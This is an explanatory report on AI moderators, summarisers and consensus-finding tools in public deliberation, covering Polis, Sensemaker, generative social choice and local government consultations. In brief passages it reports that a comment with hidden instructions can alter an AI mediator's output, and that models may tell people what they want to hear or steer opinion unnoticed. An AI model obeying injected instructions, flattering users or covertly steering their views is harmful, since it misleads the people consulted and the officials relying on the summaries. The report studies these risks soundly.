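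Stanford University's automated moderator does much less. It runs video discussions for groups of about ten people. It queues speakers, gives each up to 45 seconds, nudges people who have not spoken and intervenes when someone is uncivil. It takes the group through a list of proposals with arguments for and against each, and polls the members on whether the group is ready to move on.

*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2025) reports on a national event about climate and energy held in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. A representative sample of 962 Americans deliberated in 104 groups, and a control group of 661 only answered the surveys. Participants' views changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions. On many of these, Republican support for climate action rose from around 35 per cent to at least 55 per cent, narrowing the gap between the parties. Democrats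 became more supportive of new nuclear plants.

Some effects seem to have lasted. A year later, participants who considered climate change important were more likely to want Democrats to control Congress, while the control group showed almost no such link. Fishkin and colleagues take this as a sign that deliberation helped people connect their votes to their policy priorities.

The results cannot all be attributed to the moderator, because participants also received balanced briefing materials and questioned panels of experts, and the control group had none of this. The study therefore shows that a whole deliberative process can work with an automated moderator, but not how much the moderator adds.

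Herne and Grönlund's *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?* describes a more direct comparison from Finland, in which 671 people discussed drug policy and fuel prices after random assignment to one of three settings: face to face with a human moderator, online with a human moderator, or online with an automated one. Everyone had briefing materials and access to experts. People learned and changed their opinions in all three settings, the changes went in the same direction, and opinions became less polarised. There were slight differences in how much people changed, but overall the type of moderation did not affect the outcomes.

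This is the best evidence that automation can replace a human moderator in a well-designed process, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to run thousands of discussions at once. This evidence does not extend to language models that summarise arguments and propose compromises, because they have more ways than a speaking queue to influence what people conclude.

### Should the AI look for agreement or add missing views?

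A facilitator that looks for common ground can only work with the views that members express. If most members lean one way, it may reinforce that leaning. Xia, Wang and colleagues, in *Consensus or Diversity?*, compared this approach with an AI that looks for perspectives nobody has raised. They built a set of typical viewpoints from a Dutch climate survey of more than 12,000 people. After every two and a half minutes of discussion, this second AI picked a missing viewpoint and presented its arguments, with evidence from a prepared collection of documents.

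Four groups of four students discussed two climate policies for 15 minutes each, one with an AI that sought common ground and the other with an AI that added views. When the AI sought common ground, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned. When it added views, most groups became more moderate. Participants also said the AI that added views was better at bringing in new arguments and made it easier to disagree with the majority.

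The study had only 16 students, so it is little more than a pilot, and Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive. The groups started from different positions and discussed a different policy with each AI, and either difference could have produced the pattern. The idea deserves a larger test because it would address a weakness of small groups. A group of residents who all drive may never hear from someone who can't, and a summary of their conversation won't show that this view is missing. But the AI has considerable power over the agenda, because it decides which absent people deserve a hearing and speaks for them.

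An AI facilitator could also ask questions. *Beyond argumentation* reports two preregistered experiments with 5,000 participants on deliberation.io, a research platform. The conversations were private, between one person and an AI, so they test a technique a facilitator might use, not group facilitation itself. In what the study calls Socratic dialogue, the AI prompted people to set out the arguments for their position. In the first experiment, on gun rules related to mental health, people with extreme positions became more moderate after Socratic dialogue than after writing reflections alone, using an AI that helped them manage their emotions, or using one that corrected their grammar.

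The second experiment compared Socratic dialogue with grammar correction on abortion, handguns and voter identification. Participants with extreme views again moderated them, and they also gave more money across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. The effects after one month were mixed. Participants seem to have moderated their views because they considered other perspectives more, not because they made better arguments.

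The measure here is moderation, but a more moderate view is not necessarily better considered, since an extreme view may be right. The effects were strongest among people who were unsure of their views or easily swayed by political leaders. These people may gain most from careful questions, but may also be the easiest to steer. Participants felt just as much in control as those in the comparison groups, but this is only weak reassurance because people can be influenced without noticing.

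*How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, may help separate the effects of different uses of AI. Their experiment in Finland in spring 2026 involved about 400 university students and varied whether AI helped them learn about the topic and whether it helped combine their viewpoints. They have announced the design but not yet the results.

### When is AI influence on opinion acceptable?

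An AI that joins a discussion will probably influence it, as will a human facilitator or a briefing paper. It is hard to distinguish helpful influence from manipulation without first deciding which opinion is correct. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes using deliberative polls as the standard. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced materials, questions experts and discusses the issue in small groups. If talking to an AI shifts opinions in the same direction as a deliberative poll does, the paper treats this as initial evidence that the influence is acceptable. People who disagree about tax or energy policy could accept this standard, provided they agree that deliberative polls are fair.

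The test had three steps:

1. The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, and recorded how far average opinion had moved on each.
2. They asked 4,088 Americans for their views on some of the proposals, before and after a conversation with one of six models. Three quarters of the participants were assigned to discuss the proposals, and the rest talked about travel.
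3. They compared the average shift on each proposal with the shift in the original poll.

The six models came from OpenAI (GPT-5), Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4), Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash), xAI (Grok 4), Meta (Llama 4 Scout) and DeepSeek (V3.1). About 44 per cent of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. The shifts tended to match the direction of those in the polls, both on general political issues (p = 0.02) and on rules for AI chatbots (p = 0.01). There was no such relationship among people who had talked about travel. The models had similar effects on opinion, although participants liked some much more than others.

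The deliberative polls brought people's views closer together, but after the AI conversations people's views were slightly further apart. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans fell by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the polls and did not fall in the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell people what they want to hear, but did not test this.

These results show a weakness in comparing averages, which can hide whether people's views moved closer together. Suppose four people rate a proposal 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of ten. After a deliberative poll they rate it 4, 5, 7 and 8, and after talking to an AI they rate it 2, 5, 8 and 9. The average rises from five to six both times, so the main comparison would show no difference. Yet the gap between the highest and lowest ratings, initially six points, shrinks to four after the poll and grows to seven after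 the AI conversation.

An AI could also match a poll's result by worse means. If it invented a frightening statistic about climate change, it might move people towards climate action, as the 2021 poll did, and score well. Hewitt and colleagues accept that similar shifts do not prove that people changed their minds for similar reasons. A model might also diverge from a poll for a good reason, such as having newer evidence, so they recommend investigating large divergences one by one. They also advise against training models to match the benchmark, which would teach a model to move people towards known answers.

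The standard is not neutral, because someone has to choose the experts and write the briefing materials, and all the polls and participants were American. Stanford's automated moderator ran one of the four polls, the 2021 climate event, so the standard is not fully independent of AI either. The Finnish results suggest that this made little difference, but it would matter more if future polls used facilitators that write and summarise.

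Deliberative polls seem useful as a warning system. If a model consistently pushed people in the opposite direction from informed discussion, that would warrant investigation, especially if the shift benefited the company that made the model. Pushing people in the same direction as informed discussion would not show that the model's influence was honest.

The benchmark also tests private conversations and needs an existing poll on the same question. No such poll exists for the split between the Global Fund for Women and the other charities, and one is unlikely to exist for a town's high street. A town could instead use the design of the charity experiments, randomly leaving some discussion groups without the AI facilitator. It could then compare what the groups with and without the facilitator decide, as well as how strongly their members agree. If the decisions differed, the town could tell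 the members and ask whether they still stood by their own.

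## How can thousands of opinions be condensed without losing minorities?

AI mediators and facilitators have mostly worked with small groups. When several thousand residents write to a council, somebody has to condense their comments, and the method affects which views the council sees. In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, Grossi (2026) compares the task to forming a parliament, because a short list of ideas should represent everyone who took part. Grossi also notes that researchers have published many case studies of online participation but almost nothing on which algorithms the platforms should use.

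This section covers three methods. On Polis, a free online platform, people vote on one another's statements, and the software looks for statements that opposing camps both accept. Language models can also summarize participants' comments. Generative social choice uses a language model to write new statements and a voting algorithm to pick a short list that represents groups of participants in proportion to their size.

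### How Polis works

Polis dates from 2012 and does not need a language model, because it works only with votes. An organiser poses a question and adds some statements to start the conversation. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add short statements of their own but cannot reply to anyone. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe the analysis, which the software repeats as votes arrive:

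1. It puts the votes in a table, with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Agree counts as 1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. Most people see only some of the statements, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out people who have voted on fewer than seven.
2. It reduces the table to a two-dimensional map, using a method called principal components analysis that finds the directions in which people's votes differ most. People who vote alike end up close together.
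3. It divides the people on the map into between two and five opinion groups, choosing the number that makes the groups most compact and distinct.
4. For each group, it finds the statements that members are much more likely to agree with than everyone else is.
5. It scores every statement by how likely people in each group are to agree with it.

The score in step 5 is called group-informed consensus. For each group, the software estimates the probability that a member agrees:

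P = (1 + number who agree) / (2 + number who vote)

The extra 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody in the group has voted, and keep it closer to one half when only a few have. The software then multiplies the groups' estimates together. This is a form of bridging, which favours items approved by people who usually disagree, rather than items with the most approvals.

Suppose 100 residents vote on the high street, and Polis finds one group of 70 and another of 30:

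| Statement | Agree in group of 70 | Agree in group of 30 | Total | Group-informed consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the street to cars all day | 69 | 3 | 72 | 70/72 × 4/32 = 0.12 |
| Close it from ten until four, except to people who cannot walk far | 44 | 23 | 67 | 45/72 × 24/32 = 0.47 |

Closing the street all day has the most support, but the timed closure scores almost four times as high. *Group Informed Consensus*, a guide from the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, says the measure is meant to favour an option with 70 to 80 per cent support in every group over one that large groups could push through. The guide adds that one small group can keep a statement from scoring well if it is united.

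### Which minorities does the score protect?

The score protects the groups that the software finds, which may not match the minorities that matter. Suppose a third statement proposes a timed closure with no exceptions. In the larger group, 69 people agree with it. In the smaller group, ten agree, but the 20 residents who need a lift to the pharmacy all reject it. If Polis keeps those 20 in the same group as the other ten, the statement scores 0.33, but if it treats them as a separate group, the score is 0.04. The software will probably not separate them if they vote like the other ten on most statements.

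Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations and found that the software usually reported only two groups. To keep its opinion map stable, Polis starts each calculation from the previous one, so the groups depend partly on how the conversation developed. When Gelauff recalculated them from the final votes alone, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations and rose in 33 of those 42. Gelauff does not claim that the new groups are more accurate, but the difference matters where a minority can block a statement only if the software recognises it as a group. Gelauff advises organisers to do their own analysis after voting closes.

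Missing votes make the groups even less certain. In conversations where organisers kept admitting new statements, the typical participant voted on 15 per cent of those available. Polis fills in the missing votes with averages, which pulls that person towards the centre of the map. It corrects for this by multiplying their distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number they voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements has their distance doubled. Small and colleagues call this approach "somewhat ad hoc".

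A minority's statement also has to reach people. Polis shows a statement more often if it is new, if it helps separate the groups or if earlier voters agreed with it. Gelauff calculates that, other things being equal, a statement with ten agreements gets 121 times the priority of one with ten disagreements. If the first ten people to see a minority's statement all belong to the majority, few others may see it. A bug removed these priorities between March 2025 and July 2026, which may have given unpopular statements a better chance.

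Organisers can also remove statements, and in Gelauff's data they rejected about 45 per cent of those that participants submitted. Where rejected statements had already received at least ten votes, people had passed on them more often than on comparable statements but had not disagreed with them significantly more. This suggests that organisers were mostly removing unclear or irrelevant statements, but it is only weak evidence about the statements they rejected before anyone could vote.

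A high score does not show that people agree about anything important. In Gelauff's data, 82 per cent of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) points out that a popular opinion may be one that everybody takes for granted, with little bearing on the main dispute. Wording also affects how people vote. In a Taiwanese conversation about Uber, the company's opponents rejected the claim that taxi drivers had bad manners but did not dispute that taxi services could improve. The Computational Democracy Project's *FAQ* says that people could split evenly on every statement, but that this never seems to happen. This may be partly because agreeable statements are easy to write. A council should therefore read the most divisive statements alongside the most popular ones.

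### How Sensemaker writes a report

Polis produces scores and lists of statements, and the largest conversation in Gelauff's data had more than 7,000 statements. Jigsaw, an incubator within Google, built a free tool called Sensemaker to turn this material into a readable report. Jigsaw's *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation*, a guide for organisers, describes the process:

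1. Google's Gemini model identifies topics and subtopics and sorts the statements into them.
2. Gemini summarises the themes in each subtopic, using only the statements from that subtopic.
3. Gemini combines these summaries into an overview.
4. Within each subtopic, the software uses the vote counts to pick out statements with high agreement or disagreement.

This seems a sensible design, because the tool measures agreement from votes rather than from the model's impression of what is popular. Votes are optional, however, and a town that collects only written comments would lose this safeguard. The overview is also a summary of summaries, so a view has to be included at both stages to appear in it. Residents who cannot walk far might mention parking, buses and the pharmacy, and their shared concern could end up as a minor point under three different topics.

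According to the guide, local leaders in Bowling Green, Kentucky, found the tool useful and quick, but this does not show its summaries are accurate.

### What do AI summaries leave out?

At least seven US federal agencies report that they already use AI to help analyse public comments, according to *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026).

AI summaries do tend to under-represent minorities, but the effect is fairly small on average. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested 18 models. The researchers trained a separate, smaller model on 3,600 human evaluations of summaries to estimate, from 0 to 1, how well a summary represented each person's opinion. They then looked more closely at two questions, about tariffs and about how AI has changed people's lives, and collected 1,000 opinions on each.

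People who believed that most Americans disagreed with them scored lower than everyone else, by up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. By comparison, the overall scores of the best and worst of the 18 models differed by 0.07. The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, and these scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower than the rest. When they picked groups of the same size at random, the gap almost disappeared, so the minorities' small size does not explain the result.

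The two methods of finding minorities identified almost entirely different people. Those who felt outnumbered often held common views but expressed them hesitantly. People with unusual arguments, such as one who supported tariffs because they restart conversations about race, often did not realise their arguments were unusual. A town checking its summary for missing minorities would therefore need to do more than ask residents whether they feel outnumbered.

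These scores are only approximate, since the scoring model's correlation with human ratings was about 0.48, though the next best model's was only about 0.20. An average gap can also hide a serious omission, because a summary might represent most of a minority reasonably well but leave out one person's essential request.

Simpler automatic checks may not detect when a summary leaves out minority views. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites research showing that summaries can be similar in overall meaning and still suppress minority views. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) argues that standard measures do not adequately capture whose views a summary includes or whether it represents them faithfully.

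The 18 models' summaries improved as the number of opinions rose from ten to about 100, but not beyond that. This is a reason to summarise in batches, as Sensemaker does, though a shared concern may then be split across batches.

Some comments are lost before a model summarises anything. Spangher and colleagues collected 42.3 million public comments on US federal regulations but could extract usable material from only about 71 per cent of them, partly because their software could not read some of the files. At one agency, the proportion was as low as 43 per cent. Organisers should therefore report both how many comments people sent and how many the AI received.

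### What do AI summaries add?

There is less evidence on whether summaries invent content. The 18-model study scored summaries for representativeness, informativeness, neutrality and suitability for policymaking, but none of these scores directly measures whether a summary attributes to residents something nobody said.

*DOCKET* offers an indirect warning. Spangher and colleagues asked models to write feedback on proposed regulations, then compared it with what people had written. Only 18 to 30 per cent of the models' feedback matched real comments. The models' feedback tended to be general, with few of the citations and personal experiences that people provided. Most models agreed with the government more than with any other group (up to 68 per cent of its claims) and with labour unions least (as little as 26 per cent). Asking the models to adopt personas did not remove the skew.

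A model that summarises comments has an easier task, because it can read what people said. But if it fills gaps with assumptions, these results suggest that those assumptions may be generic or closer to the official position.

Some systems deliberately create new content. Overney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making*, worked with a school district of about 50,000 students that was redrawing its attendance zones. They selected 2,480 quotes about personal experiences and sorted them by theme. An AI model then combined three to five related quotes at a time into a story with a single narrator. People reviewed and edited the stories, and the team published 124 of them.

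In a separate experiment, stories focused on experiences produced more respect and trust than stories focused on opinions, but the narrators do not exist. If a story combines one parent's long bus journey with another's worry about diversity, readers may assume that the same people hold both concerns. The 124 stories also do not show how many people hold each view.

The published stories linked to the original quotes so that readers could check them, but only 12 per cent of users opened any of the quotes. Links are useful, but a council shouldn't rely on residents to find errors. It could ask someone to trace every claim in a summary back to a comment. The same person could check whether the summary covers two samples of comments, one chosen at random and one from groups at risk of being overlooked.

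### How generative social choice works

A single summary has to blend opposing views or describe them from outside. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) instead proposes a slate, a short list of statements that can contradict one another. Each statement represents an equal share of the participants. The paper's title refers to social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. Unlike Polis, which can only rank statements that people have submitted, this method uses a language model to write new ones.

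Fish and colleagues define a fair slate using a condition called balanced justified representation. Suppose there are n people and k statements. The organiser matches each person to one statement, with n/k people per statement (rounded up or down where necessary). The slate satisfies the condition if the organiser can do this without ignoring any group. A group is ignored if, for some rating θ:

- it has at least n/k members;
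- there is a possible statement, on the slate or not, that every member would rate at θ or higher; and
- every member rates the statement matched to them below θ.

Suppose ten residents need a slate of two statements, so n/k is five. Five residents rate "close the street to cars" at six and "keep access for people who cannot walk far" at one. The other five give the opposite ratings. A slate with two versions of the first statement fails, because the five residents who want access rate both versions at one and would all rate the missing statement at six. A slate with one statement from each side passes, because every resident is matched to a statement they rate at six.

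Now suppose seven residents want closure and three want access. If the slate has two statements, three people are too few to claim one, so a slate with two closure statements passes even though it leaves them out. With five statements, any two people who share a view could claim one, so the three residents would qualify. A slate of k statements protects only groups with at least 1/k of the participants, which means a longer slate can protect smaller minorities. If 20 of 100 residents need a lift to the pharmacy, the slate needs at least five statements to protect them.

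Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a follow-up also titled *Generative Social Choice*, consider how much space each view should get. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite, a slate with one equally long statement for each would be misleading. Their version limits the total number of words and divides them in proportion to the number of people who hold each view, so the majority view gets nine tenths of the text.

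### Why the method is fair, and what it assumes

The original algorithm builds the slate one statement at a time:

1. The language model looks for a statement that n/k of the remaining people would rate as highly as possible, judged by the least enthusiastic of them.
2. The algorithm adds this statement to the slate.
3. It removes the n/k people who are predicted to rate the statement highest.
4. It repeats these steps with everyone who is left until it has k statements.

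The algorithm cannot ignore a group, as a proof by contradiction shows. Suppose five of the ten residents would all rate some statement at five or more, but the algorithm matched each of them to a statement they rate below five. When the first of the five was removed, all five were still available, so the model could have chosen the statement they liked. It must therefore have chosen one that at least five people rated at five or more. The algorithm removed the people who rated the chosen statement highest, so the first resident must have rated their match at five or more, which contradicts the assumption.

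The proof assumes that the model can predict exactly how each person would rate any statement and can find the best of all possible statements. No real model can do this perfectly. When Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4o's predictions against 500 ratings from 100 people, the average error was 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 87 per cent of the time. The model had a lot of information about each participant, who had typically spent 26 minutes on the survey and had rated other statements, so a resident who leaves one sentence on a council website would be harder to predict.

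GPT-4o was also poor at choosing which people could agree on a statement. The researchers used clustering software to group people and asked the model only to write statements for those groups.

Boehmer and colleagues calculate how errors weaken the guarantee. Suppose the model's predictions are wrong by up to β points, and it finds statements with only a fraction γ of the best statement's support. The guarantee then covers a group only if it is 1/γ times as large as before and would rate another statement more than 2β points higher than its own. If β is one and γ is 0.8, a group that previously needed 20 members would need 25, and they would have to rate the other statement more than two points higher. Mistakes about length or about how much people like a new statement weaken the guarantee further. They also prove that no other algorithm could do much better with a model that makes these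 errors.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* described generative social choice in 2025 as the only method so far with verifiable guarantees of representation. Anyone can check the proof, but a town cannot use it to work out how large β is for its own residents. The average error in the abortion survey does not help either, because β is the largest error.

With thousands of participants, the comments may not all fit into one prompt. Fish and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee representation in every case if each prompt covers too few people. But opinions usually follow patterns, such as attitudes to tax or religion. If the patterns are simple enough, the model can work from random samples of participants. These samples don't need to grow with the number of participants, though they do need to grow quickly with the number of statements in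 the slate. According to the proof, doubling the number of statements could require samples about 16 times as large. Protecting smaller minorities is therefore considerably harder, because it takes a longer slate.

### Did people feel represented?

Fish and colleagues tested their method in August 2024 on US abortion policy. They used the views of 100 people to produce five statements. Three clearly supported abortion rights, one opposed abortion, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but accepted it in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 of them to each statement to get the best overall fit.

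Of these 100 people, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". A much simpler method came close. When the researchers gave GPT-4o all the responses and asked it for five statements, 78 people gave one of the top two ratings and three gave a rating below "well".

The researchers also looked for ignored groups by checking whether people would have preferred a statement from the other slate. The largest group with a shared complaint had five members for the algorithm's slate and nine for the simpler one. A group would need 20 members to break the fairness condition, although the researchers could not check every possible statement.

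Much of the success may therefore come from offering five statements and matching people to the one that suits them best. Many people also hold familiar positions on abortion, so five statements may cover their views better than they would cover dozens of local concerns about a high street. Gelauff cites a 2024 randomised trial by Venkat that gives the approach some wider support. In that trial, a nationally representative sample felt better represented by a summary from a social choice method than by one from Polis.

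Boehmer and colleagues tested their newer version on four sets of comments, each from 41 to 80 people, with slates of about 160 words. They sampled other possible statements and counted how many would reveal an ignored group. The proportion was 5 to 19 per cent for their method and 13 to 65 per cent when GPT-4o read the comments and wrote a slate. This advantage is larger than in the abortion trial, but GPT-4o also supplied the ratings, using a separate set of prompts, and no human participants said whether they felt represented.

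### Fake participants and coordinated voting

All three methods assume that each contribution comes from a different person. Polis makes this hard to check, because it prioritises easy access and normally identifies participants by a browser cookie. Gelauff notes that someone who clears their cookies may count as several people. Gelauff excluded two of 271 conversations from the analysis because of concerns about the integrity of the votes. The problem therefore occurs, but its frequency is unknown, because careful manipulation may leave little trace.

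Group-informed consensus protects well against crude ballot stuffing. In the high-street example, the full closure scored 0.12. If its supporters created 1,000 fake accounts that joined the larger group, the score would stay at 0.12 because the smaller group would still reject the closure.

The score is much more vulnerable to people who pretend to belong to the other side. The rule that lets a small minority block a proposal also lets a few impostors block one. Suppose 30 fake accounts vote like the smaller group on most questions but support the full closure and reject the timed one. If Polis puts them in the smaller group, the full closure's score rises to 0.53 and the timed closure's falls to 0.24. Even 15 fake accounts could cut the timed closure's score from 0.47 to 0.03 if they all opposed it and Polis treated them as a third group.

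Fake participants would affect a proportional slate differently. If 100 real residents were choosing five statements, 25 fake participants who shared a view could claim one. They could not block the other four, but they would raise the number of people needed to claim a statement from 20 to 25. The 20 residents who need a lift to the pharmacy would no longer be guaranteed a statement, even though nobody had voted against them.

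Organisers have several possible defences:

- They can verify identities. Small and colleagues describe Polis conversations that require a social media login or use an organiser's own accounts. This makes fakes more costly but may discourage people who lack an account or fear exposure.
- They can invite a random sample of residents, as citizens' assemblies do, and give each person a single login. This excludes uninvited accounts but also excludes everyone whom the lottery did not select.
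- They can group near-identical comments. Spangher and colleagues did this to limit the effect of mass campaigns, in which an organisation gives supporters a text to submit. One US proceeding on internet regulation in 2017 received about 25 million comments, many from such campaigns.

Grouping comments makes sense for listing arguments, since extra copies add nothing new, but less sense for measuring support, because real people often submit campaign letters they agree with. Grouping may also become less effective as language models make it easy to word the same argument in many different ways.

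Jigsaw advises organisers to ask their platform provider about bad actors, but a provider may check who is voting without checking how their comments could affect the model that summarises them. Tests on simpler mediators showed that a single comment with hidden instructions can change an AI-written statement. Fish and colleagues say their own method needs stronger protection against such attacks before anyone uses it for important decisions.

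They also propose a final check that does not rely on the model. Participants would vote on one another's statements alongside the AI's slate, and the organiser would adopt the slate only if none of the participants' statements revealed an ignored group. Otherwise, the organiser could repeat the process or choose a fair slate from the statements that people had voted on. This would catch a bad prediction or a hijacked statement if a participant had written a better one, but it would not catch fake participants, who could also vote in the final check.

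## What happened when governments used these tools?

Governments in Taiwan, Kentucky and California have used these tools to consult the public about real decisions. A fourth project, We the People, used them for a national conversation in the United States that did not aim to set policy. All four involved far more people than a typical public meeting, but their effects on policy are harder to find.

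vTaiwan is a consultation process that combines Polis with public meetings. Taiwan also held a citizens' assembly in March 2024 about AI and online information. In Bowling Green, the main city of Warren County, Kentucky, the county asked residents what the area should be like in 2050. Engaged California, a state programme, asked survivors of the January 2025 Los Angeles wildfires to set priorities for recovery.

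| | Who took part | What the software did | Who decided | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vTaiwan's Uber case, 2015 | Over 4,500 volunteers | Polis grouped people by their votes | Government and parliament | A draft bill |
| Taiwan's assembly, 2024 | 447 people, mostly recruited by random text message | Stanford's automated moderator ran the discussions | The government | Talks with technology companies and a claimed link to an anti-fraud bill |
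| Bowling Green, 2025 | 7,890 anonymous volunteers | Sensemaker sorted and summarised ideas | Local leaders made recommendations to the county | Nine proposed initiatives |
| Engaged California, 2025 | Volunteers affected by the fires | Generative AI helped experts turn comments into options | State and local officials | Five priorities and a list of official actions |
| We the People, 2025–26 | 2,409 people from every congressional district | AI wrote propositions and summarised answers | No public authority | A declaration of 27 ideals |

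The government projects are all at level 1 on the 0-to-5 scale described earlier, because officials could interpret the results as they wished.

### Who took part?

Bowling Green's public report, *We Asked. You answered*, records 7,890 participants, 3,940 ideas and 1,034,868 votes over 33 days in early 2025. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* reports more than 7,700 participants, "equivalent to one in 10 Bowling Green residents". That comparison uses the city's population, but Bowling Green Daily News' *BG 2050* reports that any adult who lived, worked, played or stayed in the wider region could join. The number of participants was equal to about 5 per cent of the county's population of 150,000, and some of them may have lived outside the county.

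These people chose to take part, so their views may differ from those of people who did not. A large number of participants does not solve this problem. If 80 per cent of the 7,890 supported a project and the rest of the county were evenly split, support across the county would be only 52 per cent.

Tech Brew's *How a small Kentucky city used AI to help chart a course* describes how the organisers tried to reach a wide range of people through advertising in nine languages, events at churches and visits to refugee communities. This may well have helped, but the organisers stored no demographic data, so they cannot show who responded or give more weight to under-represented groups. Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, says that the participants' demographics "closely mirrored the community", but it is unclear what evidence could support this.

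On average, each participant also voted on only 131 ideas, about 3 per cent of the total, and each idea received 263 votes. Gizmodo's *A Kentucky Town Experimented With AI. The Results Were Stunning* reports that 2,370 ideas had at least 80 per cent agreement. That agreement was among the few hundred people who typically voted on each idea, not among all 7,890 participants. Most statements on Polis attract more agreement than disagreement anyway.

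Eight days before the end, people had submitted about 5,500 statements, according to *BG 2050* (Horowitz, 2025). The final report has 3,940, so the organisers must have left out at least 1,500, unless the two sources counted differently. Many of the omitted statements may have been duplicates or unclear.

Anonymity let residents judge an idea without knowing who had proposed it, but it made it hard to check that participants had a stake in the county.

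The Bowling Green data are therefore much better for finding ideas than for measuring support. A single resident can alert the county to a road that floods. Broad agreement among participants is a good reason to investigate a proposal, but it does not show what most county residents want.

The organisers of Taiwan's assembly recruited by lottery. They sent 200,000 random text messages and received 1,760 valid responses, a rate below 1 per cent, according to *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. From these respondents they chose a group to match the population by gender, age and region, and they recruited some digital professionals separately. Liu (2024), in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, records that 447 people attended and 436 completed the surveys before and after the assembly.

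The ministry's figures cast doubt on the claim by Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, that the assembly also mirrored the population in education and occupation. Eighty-eight per cent of participants had at least a college degree, and 93 per cent needed a computer or the internet for work, against a target of about 54 per cent. The organisers weighted the results by gender, age and region, but this would not correct for education. People who are less comfortable online may be especially vulnerable to false information, so their absence matters for this topic.

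Engaged California was also voluntary and anonymous. Its *LA aligns on recovery plans* says that the state invited more than 3,000 people and received 3,977 votes on 19 policy options, or about 209 per option. Lukensmeyer refers to "tens of thousands" of participants, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. She also reports that people without reliable internet access were under-represented. Participants could write in their own language, but the platform did not translate their comments, so people who spoke different languages could not easily talk to one another.

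We the People recruited 2,409 people (Townhall, 2026), with at least five from each of the 435 congressional districts that elect the House of Representatives. This quota guaranteed geographical spread, but five people cannot represent the range of opinion in a district, and those who agreed to take part may not have been typical.

### Did AI make the analysis faster?

These tools probably save governments time, but nobody seems to have measured how much. Google Cloud says Sensemaker saved an average of 28 days of work on analysis, visualisation and report writing. According to Gizmodo, this figure comes from a survey of local leaders by Jigsaw, which built the tool. It is an estimate of how long the work would otherwise have taken, not the result of a timed comparison. Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* goes further, saying the project produced insights "in minutes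 rather than months".

A large time saving is plausible. Reading 3,940 ideas at one minute each would take about 66 hours, before anyone sorted them into the report's 12 topics and 70 subtopics. But the public report advises readers to verify its conclusions before using them for decisions, and a fair estimate of the saving would account for the time this takes.

In a better test, two similar teams would work from the same comments, one with Sensemaker and one without. Researchers would time how long each team took to produce a checked report, then ask independent readers to look for errors and missing views. Without this review, a tool that skipped difficult work could appear efficient.

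The recommendations came more than a year after the vote, despite the faster analysis. Voting closed in March 2025, and the organisers expected to deliver the recommendations late that year, but they presented them to the county's governing body on 30 April 2026. Most of that time went on meetings in which local leaders discussed the results and agreed on priorities. Sensemaker was not designed to replace these meetings.

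### What reached Warren County's plans?

The BG2050 Initiative's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) explains how the county turned the public's ideas into recommendations:

1. Local leaders formed eight groups in autumn 2024, on subjects such as housing, tourism and public health.
2. After the public vote, the groups reviewed the results alongside their own ideas and wrote separate reports.
3. InnoEngine, the consultancy that managed the project, combined the reports into nine initiatives with guidance from a steering committee. The committee included the head of the county government, the mayor and the chamber of commerce.

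The plan includes several popular ideas. Doug Gorman, who leads the county government, told the Bowling Green Daily News (*What Could BG Be?*) that redeveloping the riverfront had received over 80 per cent positive feedback. The plan calls for restaurants, music and recreation there, and Gorman told Google Cloud that the data had helped him open talks with the federal government about funding. Residents submitted 330 ideas about entertainment venues and activities, more than on any other subtopic, and the plan proposes many more venues. It also supports two other popular ideas, historic preservation and more specialist healthcare.

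This overlap does not show how much influence the public had. Riverside parks and whitewater facilities were already in development, according to the plan, and leaders may have favoured the other projects too.

The public report lists seven other subjects that residents raised often, including flooding and traffic on Scottsville Road, but none of the nine initiatives mentions either of these. The initiatives do include a convention centre, a place on Kentucky's Bourbon Trail and a concierge service for skilled workers considering a move to the area. Some of these may be good ideas, and residents did support help for new businesses, but the list seems to reflect the priorities of people who promote the region more than those of residents.

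The missing concerns may still reach a more consequential document, the comprehensive plan that Warren County is preparing for 2027, which will guide zoning and public investment. The BG2050 Initiative's *Community Sentiment Analysis* (2026) sorts the Polis results into the categories that planners use and shows where each subject had broad support, shared opposition or disagreement between opinion groups. It describes flooding as one of the most urgent concerns and traffic on Scottsville Road as one of the most immediate. It also reports that residents disliked the idea of branding Bowling Green as an "AI capital".

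The analysis is supposed to inform the planning committee's discussions, not replace them. It focuses especially on ideas that appeared in both the public vote and the leaders' groups, and some members of those groups help check how the findings become planning goals. This could make the plan more practical, but ideas that only the public supports may be less likely to get in.

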